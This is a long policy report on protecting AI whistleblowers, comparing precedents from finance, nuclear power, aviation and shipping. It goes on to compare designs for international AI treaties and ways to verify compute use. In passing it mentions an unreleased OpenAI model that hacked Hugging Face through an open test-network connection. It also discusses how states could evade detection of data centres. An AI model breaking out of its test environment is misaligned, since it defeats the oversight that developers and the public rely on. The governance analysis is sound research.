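Retaliation was common in this sample too. Employees reported no action against them by their company in only 21% of cases, and they reported being dismissed in more than a third. Whistleblowers' later income was about $6,500 a year lower than that of similar colleagues, but their expected reward was about $140,000. The income figure is only an estimate, based on the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived.

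Awards may deter fraud as well as expose it. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* describes research by Berger and Lee that scored companies on how likely their accounts were to be fraudulent. After Dodd-Frank, the score fell by up to 22% among companies that had not already faced state whistleblower laws. A separate study by Lee, also summarised by Chicago Booth, estimated that state laws and the SEC programme each reduced the probability of accounting fraud by about 7%. The scores are indirect evidence, since nobody can count undetected frauds. *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, a survey by Spagnolo and Nyreröd, nevertheless finds the overall evidence on reward programmes "rather encouraging".

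Rewards would need to be larger for AI. In Dey and colleagues' comparison, a $140,000 reward was roughly three years' pay for an ordinary employee, but a researcher on $500,000 a year earns that in less than four months. Daniel Kokotajlo risked more than ten times that reward when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

### Contracts that keep employees from regulators

SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Troutman (2025) notes that the SEC has brought many cases under the rule over contracts that merely could have discouraged a report. The first, in 2015, cost the engineering company KBR $130,000, although the agency knew of no employee whom the contract's wording had stopped from reporting.

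Two cases from 2023 resemble the dispute over OpenAI's exit terms. Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements required employees to give up whistleblower awards. The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million, partly because it withheld deferred pay from departing employees until they declared that they had filed no complaint with a government agency.

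This approach spares employees much of the risk because officials can read a standard contract and fine the company without waiting for a worker to lose their job and prove why. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. It would not stop an AI company from forbidding criticism in the press, or help an engineer who wants to tell a safety agency about a model whose dangers don't involve investors. An AI law with a similar ban that an agency could enforce before any retaliation would do more than the Senate bill's rule against waivers.

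### Nuclear power

Nuclear workers have had federal protection since 1978, under what is now section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. It covers employees of plant operators and their contractors who report a suspected violation of nuclear safety law, refuse to take part in one, or testify about one. In 1984 a federal appeals court held that a worker who had complained only to the employer was not protected. Other courts disagreed, which left workers unsure whether they could be fired for raising a concern with their employer first. Congress expressly covered internal reports in 1992.

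Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules forbid companies to punish people for raising safety concerns. If an operator does so, the NRC can fine it or take action against its licence, and the employee can also bring a claim.

In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, objected to how the Millstone plant in Connecticut refuelled a reactor. Workers were moving all the hot fuel into a storage pool about 65 hours after shutdown, when the plant's rules required them to wait 250. The breach was clear, but managers resisted for months. Galatis then went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and learned that its staff had known of the practice for years and allowed it. The case became a national scandal only after *Time* put him on its cover in 1996.

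The NRC then kept Millstone's reactors shut until the company showed it had fixed its safety problems. It also ordered independent oversight of how managers treated employees who raised concerns, and in 1997 it fined the company $2.1 million, a record at the time. Few AI regulators could do anything comparable. But Millstone shows that an expert agency can become too tolerant of the companies it supervises. Galatis needed the press to make the NRC act, and neither SB 53 nor the Senate's AI bill protects employees who report concerns to the press.

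Legal protection did not guarantee a healthy safety culture, in which staff raise problems and managers act on them. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the pressurised cooling water. Staff had recorded signs of the leak for years, but the company had put production first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined the company $5.45 million.

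OSHA completed 43 retaliation cases under the nuclear law in fiscal 2018 and 16 in 2023. The drop could mean that plants treat whistleblowers better, that fewer people work in them, or that workers have stopped expecting help, and we can't tell which from the number of cases alone. California's annual summaries of AI whistleblower reports will have the same problem, since a low number could mean that there are few problems or that workers are afraid to report them.

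### Aviation

Since 2000, a statute known as AIR21 has protected airline workers who report suspected breaches of federal aviation rules or safety law. Those rules are so detailed that a serious hazard usually involves a breach, which may be why San Francisco Public Press described the law as covering any hazard. AI has no similarly detailed rules. OSHA completed 92 AIR21 cases in fiscal 2018 and 66 in 2023.

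AIR21 originally covered airlines and their contractors. Congress expressly added aircraft manufacturers in 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. A House committee that investigated the crashes found a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who carried out safety checks on the government's behalf. Of those who responded, 39% perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

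John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing, filed an AIR21 complaint in 2017. He said the company had retaliated against him for raising problems such as defective parts going missing. Federal aviation inspectors confirmed part of what he had reported, but OSHA rejected his retaliation claim and he appealed. He died in March 2024, before a judge had heard the case.

Aviation also has a separate system for learning from errors instead of punishing people for them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

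The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

- A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes a problem, including their own mistake.
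- NASA's analysts can call the person to clarify details, and then remove names and other identifying information.
- They warn the FAA or other organisations about urgent hazards and put many of the reports in a public database.
- The FAA generally waives a fine or suspension for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

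NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports cannot be used to measure how often a problem occurs, and the system's effect on accidents is hard to separate from that of better aircraft and training. Warnings can also go unused, as when pilots reported close calls with helicopters near Reagan National Airport in Washington before a collision there killed 67 people in January 2025. Investigators later found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times in just over three years.

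A similar system would suit some AI incidents better than whistleblower law does. Suppose the engineer who noticed the open connection in OpenAI's test network had left it open herself. She would have a strong reason to keep quiet and no wrongdoing by her employer to report. By reporting confidentially, she could warn other companies to check their own networks without ending her career.

Copying NASA's method for AI would still be difficult. Airlines fly similar aircraft and gain little from hiding a confusing runway approach, while an AI company's description of a failure may reveal a valuable research method. Removing names from a report also hides less when only a few companies could have run the experiment. A system that excuses honest mistakes is the wrong place to report managers who knowingly ignore a danger, so it could only supplement legal protection.

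### Shipping

MARPOL, the main international treaty against pollution from ships, allows a ship to discharge oily water from its engine room only after cleaning it to no more than 15 parts of oil per million, a limit that an engineer can check. The crew must record each discharge in an oil record book. At sea, a crew can easily cheat by pumping the waste overboard through a bypass, known as a "magic pipe", and writing a false entry. The country where the ship is registered may be far away and have little interest in investigating.

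The United States enforces the treaty through its Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships. American prosecutors generally cannot charge a foreign ship with dumping on the high seas, but they can charge the company with bringing a false oil record book into an American port. A court may give up to half of a fine under the act to the people whose information led to the conviction, including foreign crew members.

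The largest case involved the *Caribbean Princess*, a cruise ship registered in Bermuda. In August 2013 a newly hired British engineer discovered that colleagues had used a magic pipe to dump oily waste off the English coast. He left the ship at Southampton and told the British maritime authority, which passed the evidence to the US Coast Guard. By the time American inspectors boarded the ship in New York about three weeks later, senior engineers had removed the pipe and told the crew to lie, but photographs taken before the removal revealed the deception.

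Princess Cruise Lines pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and in 2017 a judge ordered it to pay $40 million, a record for deliberate pollution by a ship. Environmental projects received $10 million of that. The engineer received $1 million, a large sum for someone at the start of his career but only 2.5% of the total. His share was that small because a whistleblower can receive up to half of only the fines under the pollution act, and the judge decides how much to award.

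The penalty hurt the company much less. Princess's parent, Carnival, made a profit of about $2.8 billion in 2016, so $40 million was roughly five days' profit. In 2019 Princess and Carnival admitted breaking the terms of their probation and paid another $20 million. Carnival had, among other things, sent teams to prepare ships before court-ordered independent inspections. In 2022 Princess admitted that it had again breached probation by failing to set up a properly independent office for internal investigations, and paid another $1 million.

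The awards also have drawbacks for crew. They are discretionary, and a sailor who stays as a witness may spend months in an American port city, away from family and unsure of finding work on another ship. Sailors whose ships never call at American ports may have no comparable reward.

Shipping is the closest precedent for combining international AI regulation with whistleblower protection. An international treaty set the rule, an insider provided the evidence, and a country whose ports the company needed imposed the penalty. A country with a large AI market could similarly require companies to file truthful records of their training runs and safety tests, and reward anyone in any country who exposed a false record. Enforcement would be harder than in shipping, because a company can serve customers from a model hosted abroad, and the evidence may be in a foreign data centre.

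### Which of these conditions exist in AI?

These laws worked best when an insider could point to a clear rule. Galatis could show that his nuclear plant moved fuel 65 hours after shutdown, when the rule required 250. A ship's engineer can check the ship's pipes against its oil record book. Few AI rules are that precise. SB 53 requires a company to follow its published safety framework, which helps but also gives the company a reason to keep its promises vague. Standard requirements for test records and sealed test networks would be easier to enforce, even if experts still disagreed about how dangerous a model was.

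A whistleblower also needs an official who understands the report and can act on it. The SEC can demand documents, and the NRC can keep a reactor shut. As of 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute had expertise in AI but lacked such powers. California's attorney general has some powers but no established staff of AI specialists. The EU's AI Office comes closer to having both, at least for breaches of the AI Act.

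There is also little penalty money to share with whistleblowers. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, so a 30% share would be $300,000. That penalty alone would fall just short of the SEC programme's threshold for an award. The EU can fine AI companies, but its Whistleblower Directive does not require member states to pay awards.

Larger fines alone would not fix this, because an award based on a penalty pays only after someone has broken a rule. Investigators can usually count the money stolen in a fraud, but the most valuable AI report might persuade a company to seal a network before anything escapes. There would then be no violation, no fine and no award for the engineer who reported the problem. A legislature could instead use a levy on frontier developers to pay a fixed sum for information that an expert agency confirms. That would reward early warnings, though the agency would have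 to judge how serious a danger had been after the company had removed it.

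## What would an international AI regime consist of?

An international AI regime would need rules for companies or governments, someone to check compliance, and consequences for those that break the rules. The proposals range from audits of each country's AI law to a worldwide ban on more capable models, enforced by military strikes as a last resort. Most borrow from older international arrangements on aviation, money laundering or nuclear power, which have worked best on countries that needed something from other countries.

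### Choices in every design

A regime can regulate AI models, the chips used to train them, or the research behind them, or it can only set requirements for its member states' laws. The choice determines who has to comply. A rule about products on the market might not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face, while a rule about research could apply to a student with a laptop.

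A regime also needs a rule for when its duties apply, and most proposals use a threshold of training compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals with thresholds from 10^21 arithmetic operations, suggested by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25, suggested by the campaign group PauseAI. Existing laws set thresholds at the top of this range or above it, with 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53. It would make more sense to regulate what a model can do, but developers can't reliably predict that before they train it.

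Somebody has to revise the threshold as better methods let developers achieve more with less computation. Miotti and Wasil want governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, think revisions may be necessary every couple of months. Most diplomats work more slowly than that. A technical staff could keep up, but governments would then be giving foreign officials power over one of their most valuable industries.

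National regulators, international inspectors or the parties themselves can check compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites under treaties signed in 1987 and 1991, without any international agency. If somebody finds a breach, the regime might publicise it, cut off trade, order a company to stop or authorise force.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

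Under jurisdictional certification, an international body certifies each state's regulation of AI rather than individual companies. Robert Trager, a political scientist, and his colleagues proposed it for civilian AI in 2023. The international body would set minimum standards, and each government would write them into law and license and inspect its own companies. The body would then audit each government's work.

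Certified countries could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. This is a market-access condition, a rule that lets a product, company or country trade only if it meets a set standard. For example, a carmaker in an uncertified country might lose its European customers because its cars contain locally made AI. The carmaker would have a strong reason to press its government for better regulation, even if it had no interest in AI safety.

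The main model for an international AI regime is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. Under a 1944 convention, countries accept each other's aircraft and pilot certificates as long as these meet ICAO's minimum standards. Since 1999 ICAO has run compulsory audits of national regulators, checking whether each country has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines. The auditors do not inspect airlines and cannot ground them. If a country fails to correct a serious danger, ICAO publishes a warning and other countries decide how to respond.

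In June 2015 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) published a warning about Thailand, whose regulator had licensed airlines without checking them properly. Japan and South Korea had already blocked some new Thai flights. The United States then downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening American routes. Thailand created a new regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017, though the American downgrade lasted until 2025.

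Flying has become much safer since the 1944 convention. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better aircraft and training explain much of that improvement, so it is hard to tell how much the audits contributed. They did not prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. An audit can establish that a country has a competent regulator, but not that the regulator was right about a particular aircraft. Other countries had relied on the judgement of the US regulator, which was one of the most respected in the world.

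An AI auditor could make the same mistake, and would have less established knowledge to rely on. ICAO's standards draw on decades of accident investigations, while specialists still disagree about how to test a model for dangerous abilities. A country can also exclude a foreign airline more easily than a foreign AI model, because it can refuse the airline permission to land, while its residents can reach the model over the internet.

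The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, relies more openly on pressure. It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. Experts from other countries assess whether a country has the right laws and whether those laws work. FATF then puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and the worst cases on a "black list", which in 2025 consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

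Banks treat business with a listed country as riskier, so the country suffers economically even without formal sanctions. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Governments therefore tend to pass the laws that FATF wants. It is much less clear that this reduces money laundering. The UN's crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system.

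FATF also has less power over large economies. In 2016 it rated the United States non-compliant with its standard on identifying the real owners of companies, but it has never grey-listed the country, partly because grey-listing depends on a country's whole record. A similar list for AI would face this problem from the start, since most frontier developers are in the United States and China, the two countries that others would find hardest to cut off.

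The most serious objection to Trager's scheme is that it leaves out military AI, so a government could escape the rules by moving a training run to its defence ministry. Trager et al. reply that arms control is desirable but will be slow, that civilian regulation suits states' existing interests, and that it could test methods for later military agreements. These are good reasons to start with civilian AI, but the same model can write business software and find security flaws for an army, so the exemption could eventually cover the systems that matter most.

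### An inspecting agency and a chip agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes international inspections and controls on chips in addition to national regulation. Under the national rules, a company would notify its government before a frontier training run. Later it might need permission, based on a written case that the run was acceptably safe. It would also have to protect the model from theft, report on its large data centres and let independent experts test the model before release.

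An International AI Agency would check that governments enforced these rules. Belfield expects it to grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. The institutes would start with joint tests and agree on common safeguards at international summits. The agency would then monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. It would also promote research and help more countries benefit from AI.

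The agency would get its leverage from a Secure Chips Agreement. Every advanced AI chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would trace its owners and make random checks. A country could import these chips only if the agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. For example, a government that wanted 100,000 chips for a new data centre would first have to pass a law on large training runs and let the agency monitor its enforcement. If inspectors later found a secret run, exporting countries could stop the next shipment.

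Belfield models the agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the chip agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes and inspects civil nuclear power. Under the NPT, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections in return for access to civil nuclear technology. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. IAEA inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, compare the amounts with a country's records, and use seals and cameras to detect any removal.

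President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helped limit their spread, as did American security guarantees and the cost of building a bomb. South Africa dismantled its weapons, joined the treaty in 1991 and let inspectors verify that the weapons were gone.

Iraq was a member too, but it ran a secret weapons programme that the IAEA discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors had mostly visited the sites Iraq declared. The IAEA later gained broader powers to look for undeclared material, but only in countries that agree to them. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone, and any of the Council's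 five permanent members can veto action.

AI may be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect. Belfield points out that each controlled nuclear product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But a country that steals a finished model does not need to repeat the training run, whereas a country that steals a bomb design still needs the plutonium. Belfield also assumes that AI progress will keep depending mainly on more computing power, and concedes that the case for the institutions he proposes would be much weaker if it didn't. There is some reason to doubt this assumption, because California's compute threshold may already miss some of the most capable developers.

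In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) raise the harder objection that the IAEA's intrusive inspections apply largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything similar. The five recognised nuclear states let the IAEA inspect only facilities they choose to offer. An AI agency on those terms would inspect countries that buy chips but not the most advanced laboratories. Trager also co-wrote the certification proposal, so the objection does not come from an opponent of international regulation.

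Belfield argues that access to chips gives countries a reason to accept oversight, and that the system could develop over years or decades, with each step creating pressure to close the remaining loopholes. That incentive should work for a country that depends on imported chips, but the argument is less convincing for the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or for China, which is building its own supply.

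Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider an international monopoly, in which one organisation controls the most advanced AI. They think this would need less intrusive monitoring, but states might have to give up some sovereignty. The United States proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Belfield suggests a smaller version, a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies carry out the largest training runs together. Rivals could easily see such a project as another competitor in the race.

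### A treaty with the power to pause development

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty that would allow development above a compute threshold only under close oversight from an international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes would audit the model, the developer's security and how the company makes decisions, and could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable.

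The three audits cover different failures. One company might store a model so carelessly that a foreign government could steal it. Another might have excellent security but let a single executive overrule its safety staff. Under this treaty, either problem could be grounds for a pause, even if the model passed every safety test.

Model audits are the weak point of such a regime. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot currently give confident assurance that a system is safe. Success in a test can also be hard to interpret, since a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggests tests whose results would convince policymakers, such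 as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

Righetti assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous, whereas Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that it is safe. With today's tests, the institutes would seldom be able to prove enough danger to justify a pause. Few frontier models could be proven safe with those tests either, so putting the burden on developers would turn the conditional treaty into something close to a ban.

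Scholefield and colleagues accept that the tests are immature. They propose combining them with the other audits, introducing the measures that already work, and leaving room to change the rules as the science improves. This is sensible, but it does not settle what risk is "unacceptable" or what happens when two institutes disagree. If a Chinese institute voted to pause an American company's model, many Americans would suspect sabotage, even if the evidence was good.

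The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, is one of the few international bodies that have ever had the power to stop an industrial project. It can order a company to suspend work to prevent serious environmental harm. By 2025 it had allowed exploration but no commercial mining, so the power remained largely untested. The United States never joined the treaty that created the authority, and in April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law. An AI developer facing a pause could similarly seek permission from a government outside an AI treaty, though it would also need a large data centre there.

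### A ban on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, believes that auditing cannot make superintelligence safe to build with present methods. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed agreement, catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence. Under the full proposal (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances while people kept using today's safe AI.

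The most detailed text is If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows which training run might produce it, the draft regulates every large run:

- Developers could carry out runs below 10^22 operations without oversight.
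- For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, their government would have to notify an international agency in advance, hand over the training code and give supervised access to the data.
- Runs above 10^24 would be illegal unless two-thirds of the agency's council approved an exemption, for example for medical technology.
- Further training of models that already exist would be illegal above 10^23.

The commentary describes the middle category as requiring a report, not approval, but in practice it would be much closer to a licence. The agency could refuse a run if it didn't get enough access to the data, and could extend its 30-day review indefinitely. The upper limit is also very low by current standards. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations, which is 20 times the limit, so people could keep using models like it but not train new ones.

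The draft would also require owners to move AI chips into registered, monitored facilities within 120 days. The rule would apply to any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their property and use it remotely. The threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations but two years to reach 10^24, so a small company could not easily exceed the upper limit in secret. The agency would also monitor chip factories and normally block sales to countries outside the treaty.

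Limits on computation would achieve little if researchers found a way to train dangerous models with far less of it. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods, more efficient AI chips, training spread across many small computers, and forms of AI other than machine learning. The agency would ban some of this research and supervise the rest. No member country could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Officials might interview researchers and track where they worked.

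The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set a precedent by making certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it. The government sued a magazine in 1979 to stop it from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violated free speech. The precedent fits AI less well because thousands of people already know the basic methods, and because an AI researcher may need only a few chips to test an idea, whereas a nuclear physicist needs rare material.

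The agency's structure comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. That organisation has 193 member states, and in 2023 it finished verifying the destruction of every chemical stockpile they had declared. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. The major powers that gave up chemical weapons had other weapons to replace them, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

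The proposed AI agency would have a council of 15 countries. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, but each would have one vote and no veto. Technical staff could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A majority of the council could order a short-notice inspection of a site where one party suspects a violation (a "challenge inspection").

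Each government would have to punish illegal research severely enough to deter it. The draft sets no prison terms, but *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that penalties for the most serious cases could be modelled on the 1946 Act, which allowed the death penalty for leaking nuclear secrets with treasonous intent. A country that broke the treaty could face more monitoring, an order to surrender chips, or sanctions. If those measures failed, or in an emergency, other members could take "Protective Actions" against it, including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They could do the same to a country that had never joined.

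The proposal's most dangerous feature is that it allows strikes on data centres. A strike in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, perhaps over a misunderstanding about what the chips were being used for. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers accept earlier action only when an attack is imminent. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a country that has not joined it.

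MIRI argues that governments would threaten force anyway if they believed a rival was about to build something lethal to everyone, and that writing the threat down would make it a clearer deterrent and allow the treaty to limit it. Unless time was short, members would have to try other measures first. They would also have to publish their reasons, minimise harm to civilians and stop once the danger had passed. The council would review each action only afterwards, when a mistaken strike could already have brought retaliation. MIRI's argument makes most sense to someone who accepts the commentary's claim that a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

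Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to keep its working centrifuges at two sites, and Israel and the United States attacked both in June 2025. The draft's commentary cites this as evidence that equipment gathered in known places is easier to destroy if a country cheats. But a government deciding whether to register its data centres might see the same history as a reason to refuse.

Critics also point out that AI promises far greater economic rewards than nuclear or chemical weapons did. Aaron Scher of MIRI concedes this in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, but argues for a ban on the grounds that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, while a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its owner as well. Governments would have a powerful reason for restraint if they believed this. But even Evan Hubinger's estimate of a risk above 10%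 makes disaster much less certain than the argument for a ban assumes.

### An agreement between rivals, or law made in stages

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue from self-interest that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped.

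Whether countries race to build AI or hold back depends on what each expects to gain. If the winner would get a safe and decisive advantage, racing is tempting even when the rival holds back. If the winner would probably lose control of its own system, a country has little to gain from racing alone and does best to hold back as long as its rival does. Each country then mainly needs assurance that the other isn't cheating.

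*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that permit verification, reporting and independent audits. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, explores how far the two countries could cooperate on such checks. Audits can reduce the fear of being cheated, but they are less useful if leaders do not believe the technology is dangerous, or if they trust their own engineers to control it, because leaders who expect to win safely still have a reason to race.

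A smaller first step, such as a framework convention, would be easier to agree on. This kind of treaty sets general aims and procedures and leaves the detailed duties to later agreements. Villalobos and Maas (2024) consider its prospects in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton argue that warnings from AI executives demand urgent international legal efforts from lawyers as well as governments.

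The ozone treaties are the best precedent. In 1985 countries signed a convention with no binding limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and two years later they added binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Scientific panels advised members on how quickly to tighten the limits, and countries have since phased out nearly all the listed chemicals. But scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again, and traced much of the increase to eastern China.

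The 1992 climate convention used the same method with much worse results, and global emissions were still rising three decades later. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the ozone-damaging products, while oil and coal supplied most of the world's energy. Frontier AI looks more like fossil fuels, because a company that gives up training a more capable model has no substitute that would earn the same money or satisfy a defence ministry.

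The risk of a framework convention is that governments sign the general part, announce a success and never agree on the limits. The Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limits on frontier training. Supporters of the gradual method can fairly answer that a convention at least creates regular meetings, shared definitions and a place to negotiate when governments become more worried, though this may be too slow if the danger arrives soon.

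Governments may also end up with several institutions instead of one. Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects AI governance to need a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping bodies for scientific advice, common standards, shared benefits and security. Overlapping bodies are easier to create because each needs agreement on only one subject, but they also make it easier for a government to choose the body with the weakest rules. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) asks whether international law should govern AI at all.

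Parts of the designs could be combined. The same international body could certify countries' laws, control their access to chips and later inspect their data centres. Although MIRI wrote a single draft treaty, it expects several treaties to divide the work, as happened with nuclear weapons. But a country cannot apply both the conditional treaty and the ban to the same training run, because the treaty would allow the run under supervision and the ban would forbid it.

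| Design | What it regulates | What triggers a duty | Who decides | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | National regulation of civilian AI | A suggested threshold of 10^24 operations | An international body sets minimum standards; governments license companies | National regulators check companies; the international body audits governments | Loss of certification, then possible bans on AI-related imports and chip sales |
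| Inspecting agency and chip agreement | Frontier training and advanced chips | About 10^26 operations, rising over time | Governments, under safeguards agreed internationally | National regulators and international inspectors | Governments halt illegal runs; exporters stop selling chips to uncertified countries |
| Conditional treaty | Models, security and company decision-making | A compute threshold | A network of AI safety institutes | Auditors overseen by the institutes | A pause if the risk is unacceptable |
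| Ban on superintelligence | Training, chips and research | Reports from 10^22 operations; a ban above 10^24 | A 15-country council and its technical staff | International inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Surrender of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes |
| Framework convention | General aims first, specific activities later | Later agreements | Member governments | Depends on the later agreements | Depends on the later agreements |

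## Could an international body detect violations?

An international body could already find large AI data centres and count the chips inside them. It could not yet confirm what those chips were computing without seeing secrets that companies and governments want to keep. Small sites are harder to find, and they matter more as developers learn to train capable models with less computation. People who work on a secret project can reveal some of what inspectors miss, but in arms control they have often suffered serious consequences for doing so.

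### Finding the chips

To verify an AI agreement, inspectors must check that declared data centres are used only as their owners say and that nobody is running an undeclared one.

Satellites help with the second task. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. From above, a data centre differs from a warehouse mainly in its cooling equipment. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size to check. Electricity records can narrow the search, though a data centre inside a factory might not stand out in them. A government could also build underground or split the work between several sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper led by researchers at RAND, therefore treats satellite images as a supplement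 to stronger methods.

Supply records are more promising because so few companies make the essential parts. Three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines that print the processors' finest circuits. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and track it to a data centre.

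Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. But the data centres it identified held only 15% of the total. Epoch AI was looking for large, visible sites, so a government with inspectors and intelligence agencies should do better. It would still have to find the remaining chips when an agreement began. After that, if registration worked, no new chips could reach a hidden site.

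Officials who enforce American limits on chip exports face a similar problem. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as an established method and video inspection as relatively established. It also describes a new method, in which officials ask a buyer at short notice to send back specific chips. A buyer who had smuggled those chips to another country would struggle to produce them. The paper suggests using export controls to test methods for later AI agreements. That would give inspectors some practice before a treaty depended on their work.

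### Checking what the chips are doing

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspections as possible now, but they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. They also reveal little about what the chips are computing, because a room of chips training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

The RAND paper proposes six layers of verification. Each could in principle detect a violation on its own, so a violator would have to evade all six.

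| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a protected record of the programs it runs | Some features exist; treaty-grade versions need development | Inspectors may distrust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | Needs development | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
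| Power and other sensors | Sensors help estimate the total computing, and trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work | Needs development | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
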